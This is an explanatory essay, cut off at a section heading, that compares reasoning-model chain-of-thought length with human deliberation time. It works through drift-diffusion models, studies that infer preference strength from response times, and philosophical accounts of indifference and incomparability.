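# Chain-of-thought length as an analogue of human deliberation time

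## Response time in people and reasoning length in models

People take longer to choose between two snacks they like about equally than between one they love and one they merely tolerate. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, reanalysed data from several runs of the standard laboratory experiment on such choices. Hungry volunteers rate pictures of snacks one at a time, then see the snacks in pairs and press a key for the one they would rather eat when the experiment ends. In the original run, 39 people made 100 choices each. Their average response time, measured from when the pair appeared to the key press, fell as the gap between the two ratings grew.

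Something that looks similar happens in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The length of this chain varies from question to question. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) includes examples from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose chains of thought anyone can read. One question is how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two of blue and half as many of white. The model reaches three, goes back over the wording three times and ends at three. Another question is how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. The model reaches the correct answer, 720, then makes about twenty more passes in which 240 and 480 come up as rival answers.

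Three kinds of task provide evidence on whether chain length behaves like human hesitation: problems with a correct answer, judgements without one (such as which of two posts is more offensive), and choices that express the chooser's preferences. The seating problem has a correct answer and the choice of snack doesn't, so a result from arithmetic may not carry over to choosing a snack.

### Counting tokens

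A token is the unit of text that a language model takes in and produces, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. The model generates tokens one after another, computing each from all the text so far, so a longer chain of thought takes more computation. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, not counting the final answer.

The cognitive scientist Andrea de Varda and his colleagues gave the same problems to people and to models, and found that the models produced longer chains on the problems that took people longer. They compared human response time with chain length rather than with seconds because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort that goes into the problem. On a single machine, response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens, with some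 further slowing as the text gets longer, according to *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026). But the same 1,000-token chain takes 20 seconds on a machine that produces 50 tokens a second and 5 seconds on one that produces 200.

Token counts compare badly across models. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) gave six reasoning models the same pairs of invented social media posts and had each model pick the post more likely to break a hate-speech policy. OpenAI's o3 averaged 304 tokens per pair, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 2,101. Since the posts were the same, this sevenfold gap comes from differences between the models. Any resemblance to human response time would therefore be in how one model's reasoning length varies across questions.

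### How training shapes the length

Much of a model's habitual length comes from reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own account, describes the procedure for a preliminary version called R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. Each attempt earns a reward $r_i$, which depends on whether the final answer is correct and whether the text follows the required format. Training then scores every attempt against its group:

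$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format, each correct attempt has an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one has an $A_i$ of about −0.58.

The formula has no term for length, so training changes length only to the extent that length correlates with success. If the correct attempts at a hard problem are mostly those that continued long enough to catch an error, long attempts become more common. When all 16 attempts at an easy question succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the question has no effect on training and does not reduce unnecessary text.

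R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, into the thousands of tokens, while its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Response length also jumped when the engineers doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so it partly reflects the limit they set. Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen responses. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), the responses of a small image-and-text model got shorter early in training even though accuracy improved. When the researchers rewarded length directly, responses got longer with no real gain in accuracy.

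The released DeepSeek-R1 had further training, first on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, later on some 800,000 filtered examples, and near the end with rewards that stand in for human preferences. Marjanović and colleagues warn that any human-like pattern in its chains may come from this curated text. The last round of reinforcement learning included general requests, which have no checkable answer, only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. The length of such a model's reasoning about a choice between snacks therefore probably comes largely from its training on mathematics and code.

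### What each measure contains besides deciding

A response time is a sum. Zylberberg and colleagues write it as

$$\text{response time} = \tau_s + \text{decision time} + \tau_m$$

where $\tau_s$ is the delay before a person starts to weigh the options, which they fix at 0.3 seconds, and $\tau_m$ is the delay between silently settling on a snack and pressing the key. For the decision time they use a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary. Real times hold more than these parts. Some volunteers chose sensibly and yet took about as long over lopsided pairs as over close ones, which may reflect procrastination, low motivation or stray thoughts.

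Reading can strongly affect response time. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), where people and models chose between rival explanations, item length correlated with response time at r = 0.669 and so accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance. The researchers therefore removed the effect of prompt length from both the response times and the token counts before comparing them. Even when questions are of similar length, a single response time is mostly noise. The features that Davidson varied in his posts explain only about 6.6 per cent of the variation in individual human times, after an adjustment for each person's general speed.

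Token counts include a different kind of padding. A model takes in the question without writing anything, so reading adds no tokens, though restating the question does. Marjanović and colleagues divided 400 of DeepSeek-R1's chains into stages, with another model doing the first annotation. A typical chain restates the problem, works through to an interim answer, reconsiders that answer any number of times and closes with a final statement. The opening and the close were about the same length in mathematics, grammar puzzles, questions with misleading context and harmful requests. Most of the difference in length between these tasks came from the reconsidering. Formatting also adds tokens. The robe chain, for example, sets out its answer under a separate heading before the actual answer repeats it.

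Some long chains are malfunctions. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) reports an experiment that limited each response to 8,192 tokens. On questions about preferences, OpenAI's gpt-oss used far fewer tokens on average than Qwen3-Thinking but hit the limit more often, and on inspection it seemed prone to getting stuck in loops. An analyst can subtract a restated question or discard a loop, but re-checking is harder to classify because it may be part of reaching the answer or may follow an answer that will not change.

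### Why researchers take logarithms

Response time and chain length cannot be negative and have no natural upper limit, so both tend to have a long tail of large values. Grok 4's chains in Davidson's experiment averaged 1,600 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,822. Because length cannot be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that some very long chains are pulling the average up.

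Five invented chains of 200, 250, 300, 350 and 4,000 tokens have a mean length of 1,020, about three times the length of the second-longest chain. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 462, because the longest chain has much less influence. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences. A rise from 2 to 4 seconds and a rise from 500 to 1,000 tokens both add 0.69 on the natural-log scale, so an analyst can compare proportional changes in seconds with proportional changes in tokens. Log transformation is also common in studies of human response times alone. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* applies it to nearly four million of them.

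The log transformation does not remove the fixed parts of a response time, such as reading and movement, and these shrink proportional differences. If the fixed parts take 0.8 seconds, a decision time that doubles from 1 second to 2 raises the response time from 1.8 to 2.8 seconds, an increase of only 56 per cent. If a model's token count doubles on the same pair of questions, that does not show that the model is more sensitive to difficulty than people are. Log-transformed data also do not always form a bell curve. Davidson's human times had a single peak on the log scale, but a statistical test rejected a single peak for five of the six models.

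### Comparing questions and comparing attempts

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so a second attempt at the same question gives a different chain of thought. The invented numbers below show three attempts at each of two questions.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 200 tokens, correct | 250 tokens, correct | 450 tokens, wrong | 300 |
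| Hard question | 900 tokens, correct | 1,200 tokens, wrong | 1,500 tokens, wrong | 1,200 |

A between-item comparison compares the averages of different questions, and here the hard question takes four times as many tokens. A within-item comparison compares attempts at the same question, and in each row the wrong attempts are longer than the correct ones. Both patterns can hold at once. Pooling all six attempts gives an average of 1,050 tokens for the wrong ones and 450 for the correct ones, but doesn't show how much of that gap comes from the questions.

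Between-item comparisons can be confounded by any other difference between the questions, such as wording, length or familiarity from training. Within-item comparisons remove these differences, but the remaining variation is mostly chance, so they cannot show how a question's difficulty affects reasoning length. They are also easier to run on models than on people, since a person choosing between the same two snacks again may remember the earlier choice.

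The abstract of *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by de Varda and colleagues, distinguishes prediction "within tasks" from prediction "across tasks". The term "within tasks" can mislead, because such prediction still compares different questions of one type and is therefore a between-item comparison in the sense used here.

### Three strengths of the analogy

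How much reasoning length has to share with response time depends on what one wants to do with it.

The weakest useful claim, *same ordering*, is that a model writes more on the questions that take people longer. This would be enough for some practical purposes. Davidson suggests that long chains could mark moderation cases for human review, and a moderator who sorts a queue this way doesn't need to know why the ordering holds. It could hold merely because long questions slow people down and also give a model more to restate.

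*Similar cause* is the stronger claim that the same property of a question, whether the number of steps it needs or the closeness of two options, lengthens both human response time and model reasoning. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that a matching order cannot establish this, because models train on data in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions and may just reproduce that pattern. Testing the claim requires changing one property and seeing whether the lengths change, as Davidson does by fixing in advance how far apart two posts are in offensiveness. He also fairly replies to this line of criticism that two systems with very different internals can spend effort in similar ways if each has adapted to the same task. Similar cause therefore requires length to respond to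 the difficulty itself rather than to something that merely accompanies it, but does not require people and models to share a mechanism.

The strongest claim is that preference strength can be inferred from duration. An observer who sees someone pause for a long time over two snacks guesses that the person likes them about equally, and the corresponding guess about a model would be that a long chain means its preference is weak. Other causes can also affect duration, which makes this inference harder. Even with people the guess needs care, because they choose faster between two snacks they like a lot than between two they like less, even when the gap between the ratings is the same.

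An example with invented figures shows how much stronger this claim is than the claim that the ordering is the same. Suppose that half of all choices are close, and that a person is slow on 60 per cent of the close ones and 30 per cent of the rest. A slow response then raises the probability that the choice was close from 50 to 67 per cent. Suppose also that a model writes a long chain on 60 per cent of close choices and 50 per cent of the rest. The ordering is the same, because close choices still get long chains more often than the rest, but a long chain raises the probability that the choice was close only to 55 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing.

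## How the drift-diffusion model explains slow close choices

The guess that a long pause means a weak preference is based on a theory of how people choose. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed the drift-diffusion model in 1978, and in the 1980s Jerome Busemeyer applied models of the same family to economic choice. In Ratcliff's model, one process determines both the choice and how long it takes, so response times can carry information about preferences.

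### Evidence, drift and boundaries

Someone comparing two snacks doesn't know exactly how much they would enjoy each. On one reading of the model, which Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, call "preference discovery", each moment of thought supplies a noisy hint about which is better, and the person keeps a running total of the hints. Call the total $x$, positive when the hints so far favour snack A and negative when they favour snack B. A choice then goes like this:

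1. The total starts at zero, halfway between the two boundaries, if the person has no leaning before the snacks appear.
2. In each short interval $dt$ the total changes by $dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$. The drift rate $v$ is the average speed towards A, $s$ is the size of the noise, and $dW$ is a random draw with mean zero and variance $dt$.
3. The person chooses A if the total reaches $+a$ first, and B if it reaches $-a$ first. The time this takes is the decision time.
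4. The response time adds a non-decision time for seeing the snacks and pressing the key.

In preference choice, the drift rate is proportional to the value difference, $v = \beta(u_A - u_B)$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the values a person places on the two snacks and $\beta$ is their sensitivity to the difference. Multiplying $a$, $v$ and $s$ by the same number changes nothing observable, so researchers fix one of them by convention. In the examples below, $s = 1$.

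Noise dominates the total at first. With $v = s = 1$, the drift adds 0.01 in a hundredth of a time unit, while the noise typically adds or subtracts 0.1. After one time unit, the drift has added 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Drift grows in proportion to time, but noise grows only with the square root of time, so the total becomes a better guide to which option is worth more the longer it accumulates.

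If A is the better option, so that $v$ is positive, the probability of choosing it and the mean decision time are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right)$$

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as the number inside it grows. The second formula follows from the first. Take $a = s = v = 1$. The total ends at $+1$ in 88 per cent of choices and at $-1$ in the other 12 per cent, so its average finishing place is 0.76. Since it moves towards A at an average speed of 1, it must take 0.76 time units on average to get there.

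When the drift is zero, the average finishing place is also zero, so this argument doesn't give the mean decision time. We can instead use the average square of $x$, which grows by $s^2$ per unit of time and must equal $a^2$ at the end. The mean decision time is therefore $a^2/s^2$, and the formula for the mean time tends to the same value as $v$ goes to zero.

### Close choices and wide boundaries

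The table gives both quantities for four drift rates, first with the boundary at 1 and then with the boundary at 2.

| Drift rate $v$ | $P$, $a = 1$ | Mean time, $a = 1$ | $P$, $a = 2$ | Mean time, $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.9997 | 1.00 |

Close choices are slow because little pulls the total toward either boundary. It wanders back and forth until the noise happens to carry it to one of them. A person who values the snacks equally still chooses, but the choice is random and takes longer than one between any other pair.

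This can be wasteful, and someone who suspects the options are equal might do better to stop early. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which people had a fixed amount of time and earned money for each choice. They spent a long time on pairs where little was at stake, and a forced cut-off raised their earnings.

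Small differences in value change the mean decision time only slightly. With the boundary at 1, raising the drift from 0 to 0.5 increases the probability of choosing the better option from 50 to 73 per cent but shortens the average decision by only 8 per cent.

Individual times also vary widely around these means, and a long time is better evidence of how close the options were than a short one. With the boundary at 1, 14 per cent of decisions finish within 0.3 units when there is no drift, and 33 per cent do when the drift is 2, so a quick decision could easily come from either. But 11 per cent of decisions last more than 2 units with no drift, compared with only 0.3 per cent with a drift of 2, so a very slow decision almost certainly came from a close pair.

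The boundary represents caution. Doubling the boundary from 1 to 2 roughly doubles the time of the easiest choice in the table, where accuracy was already close to its maximum. At a drift of 0.5, the same change more than triples the time and raises the probability of the better choice from 73 to 88 per cent. At zero drift, it quadruples the time and gains nothing, because neither option is better. A cautious person is therefore slower on every choice, and by the largest factor on close ones.

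Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, found a difference of this kind between 42 students, watched by a researcher, and 164 unsupervised online workers when both groups chose between pairs of films, mathematicians, musicians and other items. The students took about two seconds to choose between Gauss and the lesser-known l'Hôpital, whom only 11 per cent of them preferred, and 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, which split them 59 to 41.

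The online workers were faster on average (2.11 seconds versus 3.18), their choices were closer to random, and their response times correlated less strongly with the closeness of the pair. Narrower decision boundaries would produce all three differences. However, Wang and Zaman measured closeness by how much people disagreed, and a group can split evenly over two films even when everyone in it has a clear preference.

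Differences in caution also make decision times ambiguous. A decision takes 1.00 units on average both for a hasty person with no preference ($a = 1$, $v = 0$) and for a careful person with a very strong one ($a = 2$, $v = 2$). Choices alone are ambiguous too. A hasty person with a drift of 1 and a careful person with a drift of 0.5 both pick the better option 88 per cent of the time, and only their average decision times, 0.76 and 3.05 units, distinguish them.

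Berlinghieri and colleagues use this to measure the boundary and the drift rate. How often a person picks A over B gives the product of the two, and the mean time taken to choose then separates them. If drift rates reflect differences in value, the drift rate between A and B must equal the drift rate between A and C plus the drift rate between C and B.

The method was tested on two existing experiments in which the true values were known. In one, 20 people chose between Japanese characters after learning by experience how often each one won a reward. In the other, 70 people chose between arrays of coloured squares, with each colour worth a set amount of money. On average, the recovered values rose linearly with the probability of winning and almost linearly with the amount of money. The model fitted the mean choice times well, except that people chose between two high-value options faster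 than it predicted.

### Fast and slow errors

An error is a wrong answer when the choice has a correct one, but in a preference choice it means picking the option the person values less. Researchers can identify that kind of error only from the person's other choices.

With a constant drift rate and a starting point midway between the boundaries, errors take as long as correct choices. Every path that the total can take to the correct boundary has a mirror image that reaches the wrong boundary in the same time. The mirror image is less likely by the same factor, $e^{2av/s^2}$, for every path. With $a = s = v = 1$ this factor is about 7.4, so correct choices outnumber errors by about 7.4 to 1 among both quick and slow decisions.

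In real data, errors are often slower or faster than correct choices, and two additions to the model account for this. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* describes one of them, which is to let the drift rate vary between occasions. Suppose the drift rate is 2 on half of all occasions and 0 on the rest, perhaps because attention comes and goes. Nearly all the errors then happen on the occasions without drift, which are also slower, so errors take 0.98 units of time on average and correct choices take 0.66.

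The other addition lets the starting point vary. Suppose the drift is always 1, but the total starts at $+0.5$ half the time and at $-0.5$ the other half. Most errors come from starts near the wrong boundary, where the total has a short way to go, so errors take 0.46 units on average and correct choices take 0.65.

A starting point that always leans the same way has a different effect, slowing choices that go against a person's general taste even if the drift never varies. A person who usually likes gambles may start every choice at $+0.5$, on the side of the gamble. If the drift is again 1 towards the gamble, choosing it takes 0.42 units on average. Turning it down takes 0.99, because the total has to cross most of the distance between the boundaries.

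### Recovering preferences from response times

The explanation so far goes from preferences to decision times. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether preferences can also be inferred from decision times, using four sets of choices about money. In two sets, 61 and 39 people chose between a sure amount and a gamble that could lose money. In another, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later. In the last, 30 people chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger.

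From each person's choices alone, they estimated a number that measured the relevant preference. For gambles, this was loss aversion, the weight a person gives to a dollar lost compared with a dollar won. Each question has an indifference point, the value of that number at which the two options are equally good. In every data set, people were slowest on the questions whose indifference point matched their own number.

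All 61 people were first asked to accept or refuse the same gamble, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone with a loss aversion of 1.6 would be indifferent, since 1.6 times 7.50 is 12. Forty-four people refused, which put them all above 1.6 but didn't show how far above. Their response times gave some indication, since those who refused quickly tended to have higher loss aversion as estimated from all 30 of their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was about as large (0.41) but could have been chance. These correlations are surprisingly high for a single response time, though ranking people by it would still put many in the wrong order.

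Using a few more questions helped in most cases. Konovalov and Krajbich took the four to ten most lopsided questions in each of the other data sets and kept only the people who gave the popular answer to every one. The correlation between their median time on these questions and their estimated tastes ranged from 0.50 to 0.84, in groups of 19 to 26 people.

They also tried to estimate tastes from response times alone. One response time isn't enough, because a quick choice between $25 today and $40 in two weeks could come from a very patient person or a very impatient one. A second question can distinguish them. If the later sum rises to $50 and the person slows down, the better offer has brought them closer to indifference, so they must have been leaning towards the $25.

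One version of the method fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's response times. A simpler version averaged the indifference points of the slowest tenth of each person's choices. The table shows how well each set of estimates correlated with the estimates from the choices themselves.

| Taste | Drift-diffusion model | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Impatience | 0.57 | 0.71 |
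| Dislike of getting less than the stranger | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of getting more than the stranger | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The simpler method did better for all four tastes, probably because very slow choices almost always come from near indifference and because the full model requires estimating several quantities from limited data. A random tenth of the choices gave estimates with no useful relation to the person's taste. However, the method had the advantage that the researchers knew what trade-off each question posed and had many choices from each person, from 48 for the dislike of getting less to more than 200 for loss aversion and impatience. They could therefore compare each person's slow choices with their fast ones.

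People also took longer over choices they later reversed. In two of the data sets, people answered every question twice. For choices between money now and money later, the median time for a first choice was 1.36 seconds if the person later reversed it and 1.17 seconds if they repeated it. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. Slow choices also matched the person's estimated preferences less often than fast ones. With gambles, for example, 80 per cent of slow choices matched, compared with 89 per cent of fast ones.

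Both patterns held after Konovalov and Krajbich adjusted for the value difference. Under the model with constant drift and a central start, they should then have disappeared. As in the two explanations for slow errors given above, Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that the same question may be harder on some occasions than on others, or that people may start out leaning towards the kind of option they usually prefer.

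### How people read hesitation

People seem to infer the strength of a preference from decision time without any training. Gates and colleagues showed 415 participants videos of someone choosing between two covered bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds, and asked how strongly the person preferred the chosen item. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference), each extra second lowered the rating by about 2.9 points. About one participant in ten ignored the time and always reported the strongest possible preference.

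In a second experiment, 478 participants watched the person choose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9 seconds, and then guessed how the person would choose between B and C. The person chose A both times, so only the speed of the choices could indicate whether they preferred B or C. The slower choice suggests that C came closer to A, and participants did lean towards C, by 8 points on a scale where 50 meant certainty. When the choices alone implied the answer, as when the person had chosen B over A and A over C, participants leaned towards the correct option by 22 to 25 points. So they used the timing but gave it much less weight than the choices.

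Three further experiments told participants whether the person was feeling cautious or careless. When response times were the same, participants inferred a stronger preference from the cautious person. This matches the model, in which a cautious person has a wider boundary and needs a higher drift rate to reach it in the same time. The model also predicts that response time should affect these inferences more when the person is cautious. This effect was clearly absent in one experiment, too weak to separate from chance in another and barely detectable in the third. In two of the three experiments, many participants had also missed or disbelieved the description of the person's mood. The videos were staged, so these results show how observers interpret a pause, but not whether they would interpret a real one correctly.

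### When the inference fails

Psychologists have also inferred from response times that fast choices come from intuition and slow ones from deliberation. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) argue that differences in preference strength can produce the same pattern. Suppose an experimenter pairs good ales with poor bourbons. Most people will strongly prefer the ale, so they will choose it quickly, and the experimenter may conclude that a taste for ale is intuitive. A colleague who pairs good bourbons with poor ales will conclude the opposite.

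Krajbich and colleagues found such a misleading pattern in their own data. Twenty-five people chose 70 times between a selfish and a generous division of money, and took 2.8 seconds over selfish choices and 3.1 over generous ones. They also chose selfishly 64 per cent of the time, because many of the questions made generosity expensive. When the researchers compared choices with equal differences in value, they found no detectable difference in speed.

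Krajbich and colleagues then set out to reverse a published result. Rand, Greene and Nowak had reported in 2012 that people who decided faster gave more to a common fund, which suggested that cooperation is intuitive. In the new version, 175 people each had 40 units to keep or contribute, and every contributed unit paid a fixed amount to each of the four group members. When that amount was 0.9, the giver lost 0.1 for each unit contributed and the other three gained 2.7 in total. When it was 0.3, the giver lost 0.7 and the others gained 0.9 in total.

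| Payment per member | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The fast deciders gave less when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. In the middle row, which used the original payment, the difference could be chance. If fast choices were intuitive and intuition favoured cooperation, the faster half should have given more in every row. Speed alone therefore can't show an intuitive pull towards cooperation, though these results don't rule one out, and Krajbich and colleagues accept that it might show up under time pressure. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on a similar study, point out that even if intuitive choices are fast, fast choices may not be intuitive.

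Inferring a weak preference from a slow choice has the same logical form and is open to the same objection. Close choices are slow, but so are cautious choices, complicated choices and choices made by someone who is distracted. Konovalov and Krajbich got useful estimates because their tasks kept most of these other factors constant. The choices were also quick, mostly taking between one and three seconds. They warn that in longer decisions some people may work through a chain of logic, so a long response time could reflect careful thought leading to a firm conclusion. One researcher could then take a long response time as a sign that the person is well informed, while another could take the same response time as a sign that the person has nothing to go on.

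Response times may also be less closely related to choices for preferences than for questions with a correct answer. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024) compared two tasks in an experiment with 300 people. In one, participants chose between money for themselves and money for someone else. In the other, participants judged which of the same two numbers was larger. In exploratory analyses, response times were more closely linked to behaviour in the number task than in the money task.

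Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) work out in *Time Will Tell* what response times can establish when an analyst knows little about the noise in someone's choices. Choosing x over y more than half the time does not prove that a person values x more. Suppose x seems better by 1 unit 60 per cent of the time, and y seems better by 3 units the other 40 per cent. The person usually picks x, yet y is better by 0.6 units on average. Response times would reveal this, because the person would choose y very quickly when it seemed much better.

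In a 2018 working version, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to x, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of x-choices and y-choices that the person has finished by time $t$. If $p$ is more than one half and

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

then x is worth at least as much to the person as y, whatever the shape of the noise. When $p$ is 0.75, for instance, the share of y-choices finished by any moment may be at most three times the share of x-choices. Data from the standard drift-diffusion model always pass this test. In its symmetric form the two shares are equal at every moment, so the condition holds whenever the person chooses x more than half the time.

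If the noise is symmetric, researchers can also use response times to rank two options that the person never compared. Suppose someone usually chooses z over both x and y. Choices should be slower when z is paired with the option closer to it in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the times to compare are those by which the person has made a fraction $(1-p)/p$ of the choices of z, where $p$ is how often z wins that comparison. If z beats x 80 per cent of the time and y 60 per cent of the time, these are the times by which a quarter of the choices of z over x and two-thirds of the choices of z over y are complete.

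The fraction $(1-p)/p$ comes from the symmetry. If z is better than x by $m$ on average, the momentary difference exceeds $2m$ exactly as often as it falls below zero, which is the $1-p$ of occasions when x wins. The fastest $(1-p)/p$ of the choices of z are therefore those in which z seemed better by more than $2m$. The slowest of these shows how long a choice takes when the difference is $2m$, and the analyst can compare that time with the corresponding time for y. Comparing mean or median times has no such guarantee.

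These results require enough repeated choices to show the spread of decision times. They also assume that decision time depends only on how far apart the two options seem at that moment, which fails when people choose quickly between two things they like a lot. If z and x are both favourites and y is mediocre, a quick choice between z and x will make the gap between them look larger than it is, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the person likes y better than x.

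## Close, conflicted, indifferent and incomparable options

The methods described so far assume that a person places some value on each option and that the difference between the two values determines how hard the choice is. People also hesitate over choices that don't fit this description well.

### Four kinds of hard choice

In a close choice, the options differ little in value, as with two apples that are alike except that one is slightly riper and so slightly better. In a conflicted choice, each option is better in some respect that matters, as with a dull, well-paid job and an interesting, badly paid one. Indifference means valuing two options equally, as with two identical banknotes. Incomparability means neither preferring one option nor valuing both equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person who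 could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

A conflicted choice can also meet one of the other definitions. Three people might each see the appeal of both an interesting job and a well-paid one. The first is deep in debt and takes the well-paid job without hesitating. The second finds the jobs almost equal overall, and the third cannot rank them. All three face a conflict, but only the second faces a close choice.

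Close choices are also easy to confuse with indifference. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, cite the psychologist Duncan Luce's example of a long row of cups of coffee, each with one gram more sugar than the last. A drinker can't tell neighbouring cups apart but clearly prefers one end of the row to the other. If failing to notice a difference meant valuing two cups equally, every cup would have the same value, including those at the two ends.

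### The small-improvement test

Indifference and incomparability look alike at first, because in both cases the person prefers neither option. To separate them, philosophers improve one option slightly. Call the legal career A, the musical career B, and the legal career with a small pay rise A+. Suppose that:

1. The person prefers neither A nor B.
2. The person prefers A+ to A.
3. The person still does not prefer A+ to B.

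If A and B were equal in value, anything better than A would also be better than B, so the second statement would rule out the third. The person therefore has no ranking of the two careers. With banknotes, by contrast, adding a coin to one settles the choice immediately. The pay rise must be large enough for the person to want it. Otherwise the second statement fails, as it would if the improvement were one more gram of sugar.

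Philosophers disagree about what the test shows. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such careers are comparable through a fourth relation, "on a par", which is distinct from better, worse and equal. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the phrase "better than". Gustafsson (2013) argues that some of the comparisons in the test may be indeterminate. All these positions allow for a person who remains undecided after the pay rise, so we can make predictions about deliberation time without settling the dispute.

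Indifference is hard to recognise when researchers can only observe choices. Suppose a person values two careers equally, and then one of them gets a pay rise. In the drift-diffusion model with the boundary and the noise both at 1, a pay rise that adds 0.1 to the drift rate increases the share of choices going to the improved career from 50 to 55 per cent. A researcher would need roughly 800 repeated choices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this change. A person who picks the other career both before and after the pay rise may therefore have been indifferent, with noise in their choices.

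### Ties that the chooser has to discover

The simple drift-diffusion model predicts that people choose most slowly between equally valued options, which is plausible for two snacks but absurd for two banknotes of the same value. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) explains this difference by the chooser's initial beliefs.

A constant boundary is the best policy for someone who knows how much the options differ but not which is better. If the evidence still favours neither option after a long time, they can't conclude that the options are equal, because they have already ruled that out. They have to treat the evidence so far as noise and continue as if they had just begun.

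Fudenberg and colleagues instead let the chooser learn how different the options are. Their argument runs as follows:

1. At the start, the chooser doesn't know what either option is worth, and the difference could be large or close to zero.
2. Each moment of thought supplies a noisy hint about both values, at a fixed cost.
3. As hints accumulate, the chooser's estimates become more precise, so each further hint changes them less.
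4. More thought is useful only if it might change the choice, and the gain is then only the amount by which the other option is better.
5. If the evidence still favours neither option after a long time, the chooser has precise estimates that are almost equal, so a change of mind would gain very little.
6. More thought then costs more than it is worth, and the chooser stops and picks one.

The boundary must therefore shrink towards zero as time passes. There is no known exact formula for it, but Fudenberg and colleagues give a close approximation:

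$$b(t) \approx \frac{1}{2c\alpha^2\left(1/\sigma_0^2 + t/\alpha^2\right)}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of thinking per unit of time, $\alpha$ is the noise in the hints about each option, and $\sigma_0$ is the chooser's initial uncertainty about each option's value. With $c = 0.05$ and $\alpha = \sigma_0 = 1$, the boundary is $10/(1+t)$.

Suppose the running total favours A by 1.5. After one unit of time, the boundary is at 5. The chooser estimates that A is better by 0.75, but with a standard deviation of 1, so it is worth continuing. After nine units, the boundary has fallen to 1. From the same total, the chooser now estimates that A is better by only 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.45, and stops.

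The shrinking boundary shortens deliberation over ties, but they remain the slowest choices on average, as in the simple model. The choice between banknotes is quick because of the first premise. Nobody is uncertain about the value of two copies of the same banknote, so $\sigma_0$ is zero, the boundary starts at zero and the chooser takes either one immediately. Indifference can therefore produce the longest deliberation if the person has to discover it and the shortest if it is obvious.

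The same reasoning applies to different kinds of goods. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to spend longer choosing between two apartments than between two lunches, even if both pairs differ in value by the same amount, because people start out less certain what an apartment will be worth to them.

If the boundary shrinks, late decisions are based on weaker evidence and should be worse than early ones. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) tested this on more than 80,000 moves by professional chess players, using a chess engine to judge each move. Players took longer when the gap between the best and second-best moves was smaller, and their faster moves were better. Both results fit the theory, but they don't prove that the boundary shrinks, because a drift rate that varies between occasions also makes errors slow.

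Fudenberg and colleagues' prediction about ties also depends on the second premise, that the utility lost per second of thinking is roughly steady. They show that if this loss can vary over time, any boundary, including a constant one, is optimal for some pattern of losses.

### How surely people know the values

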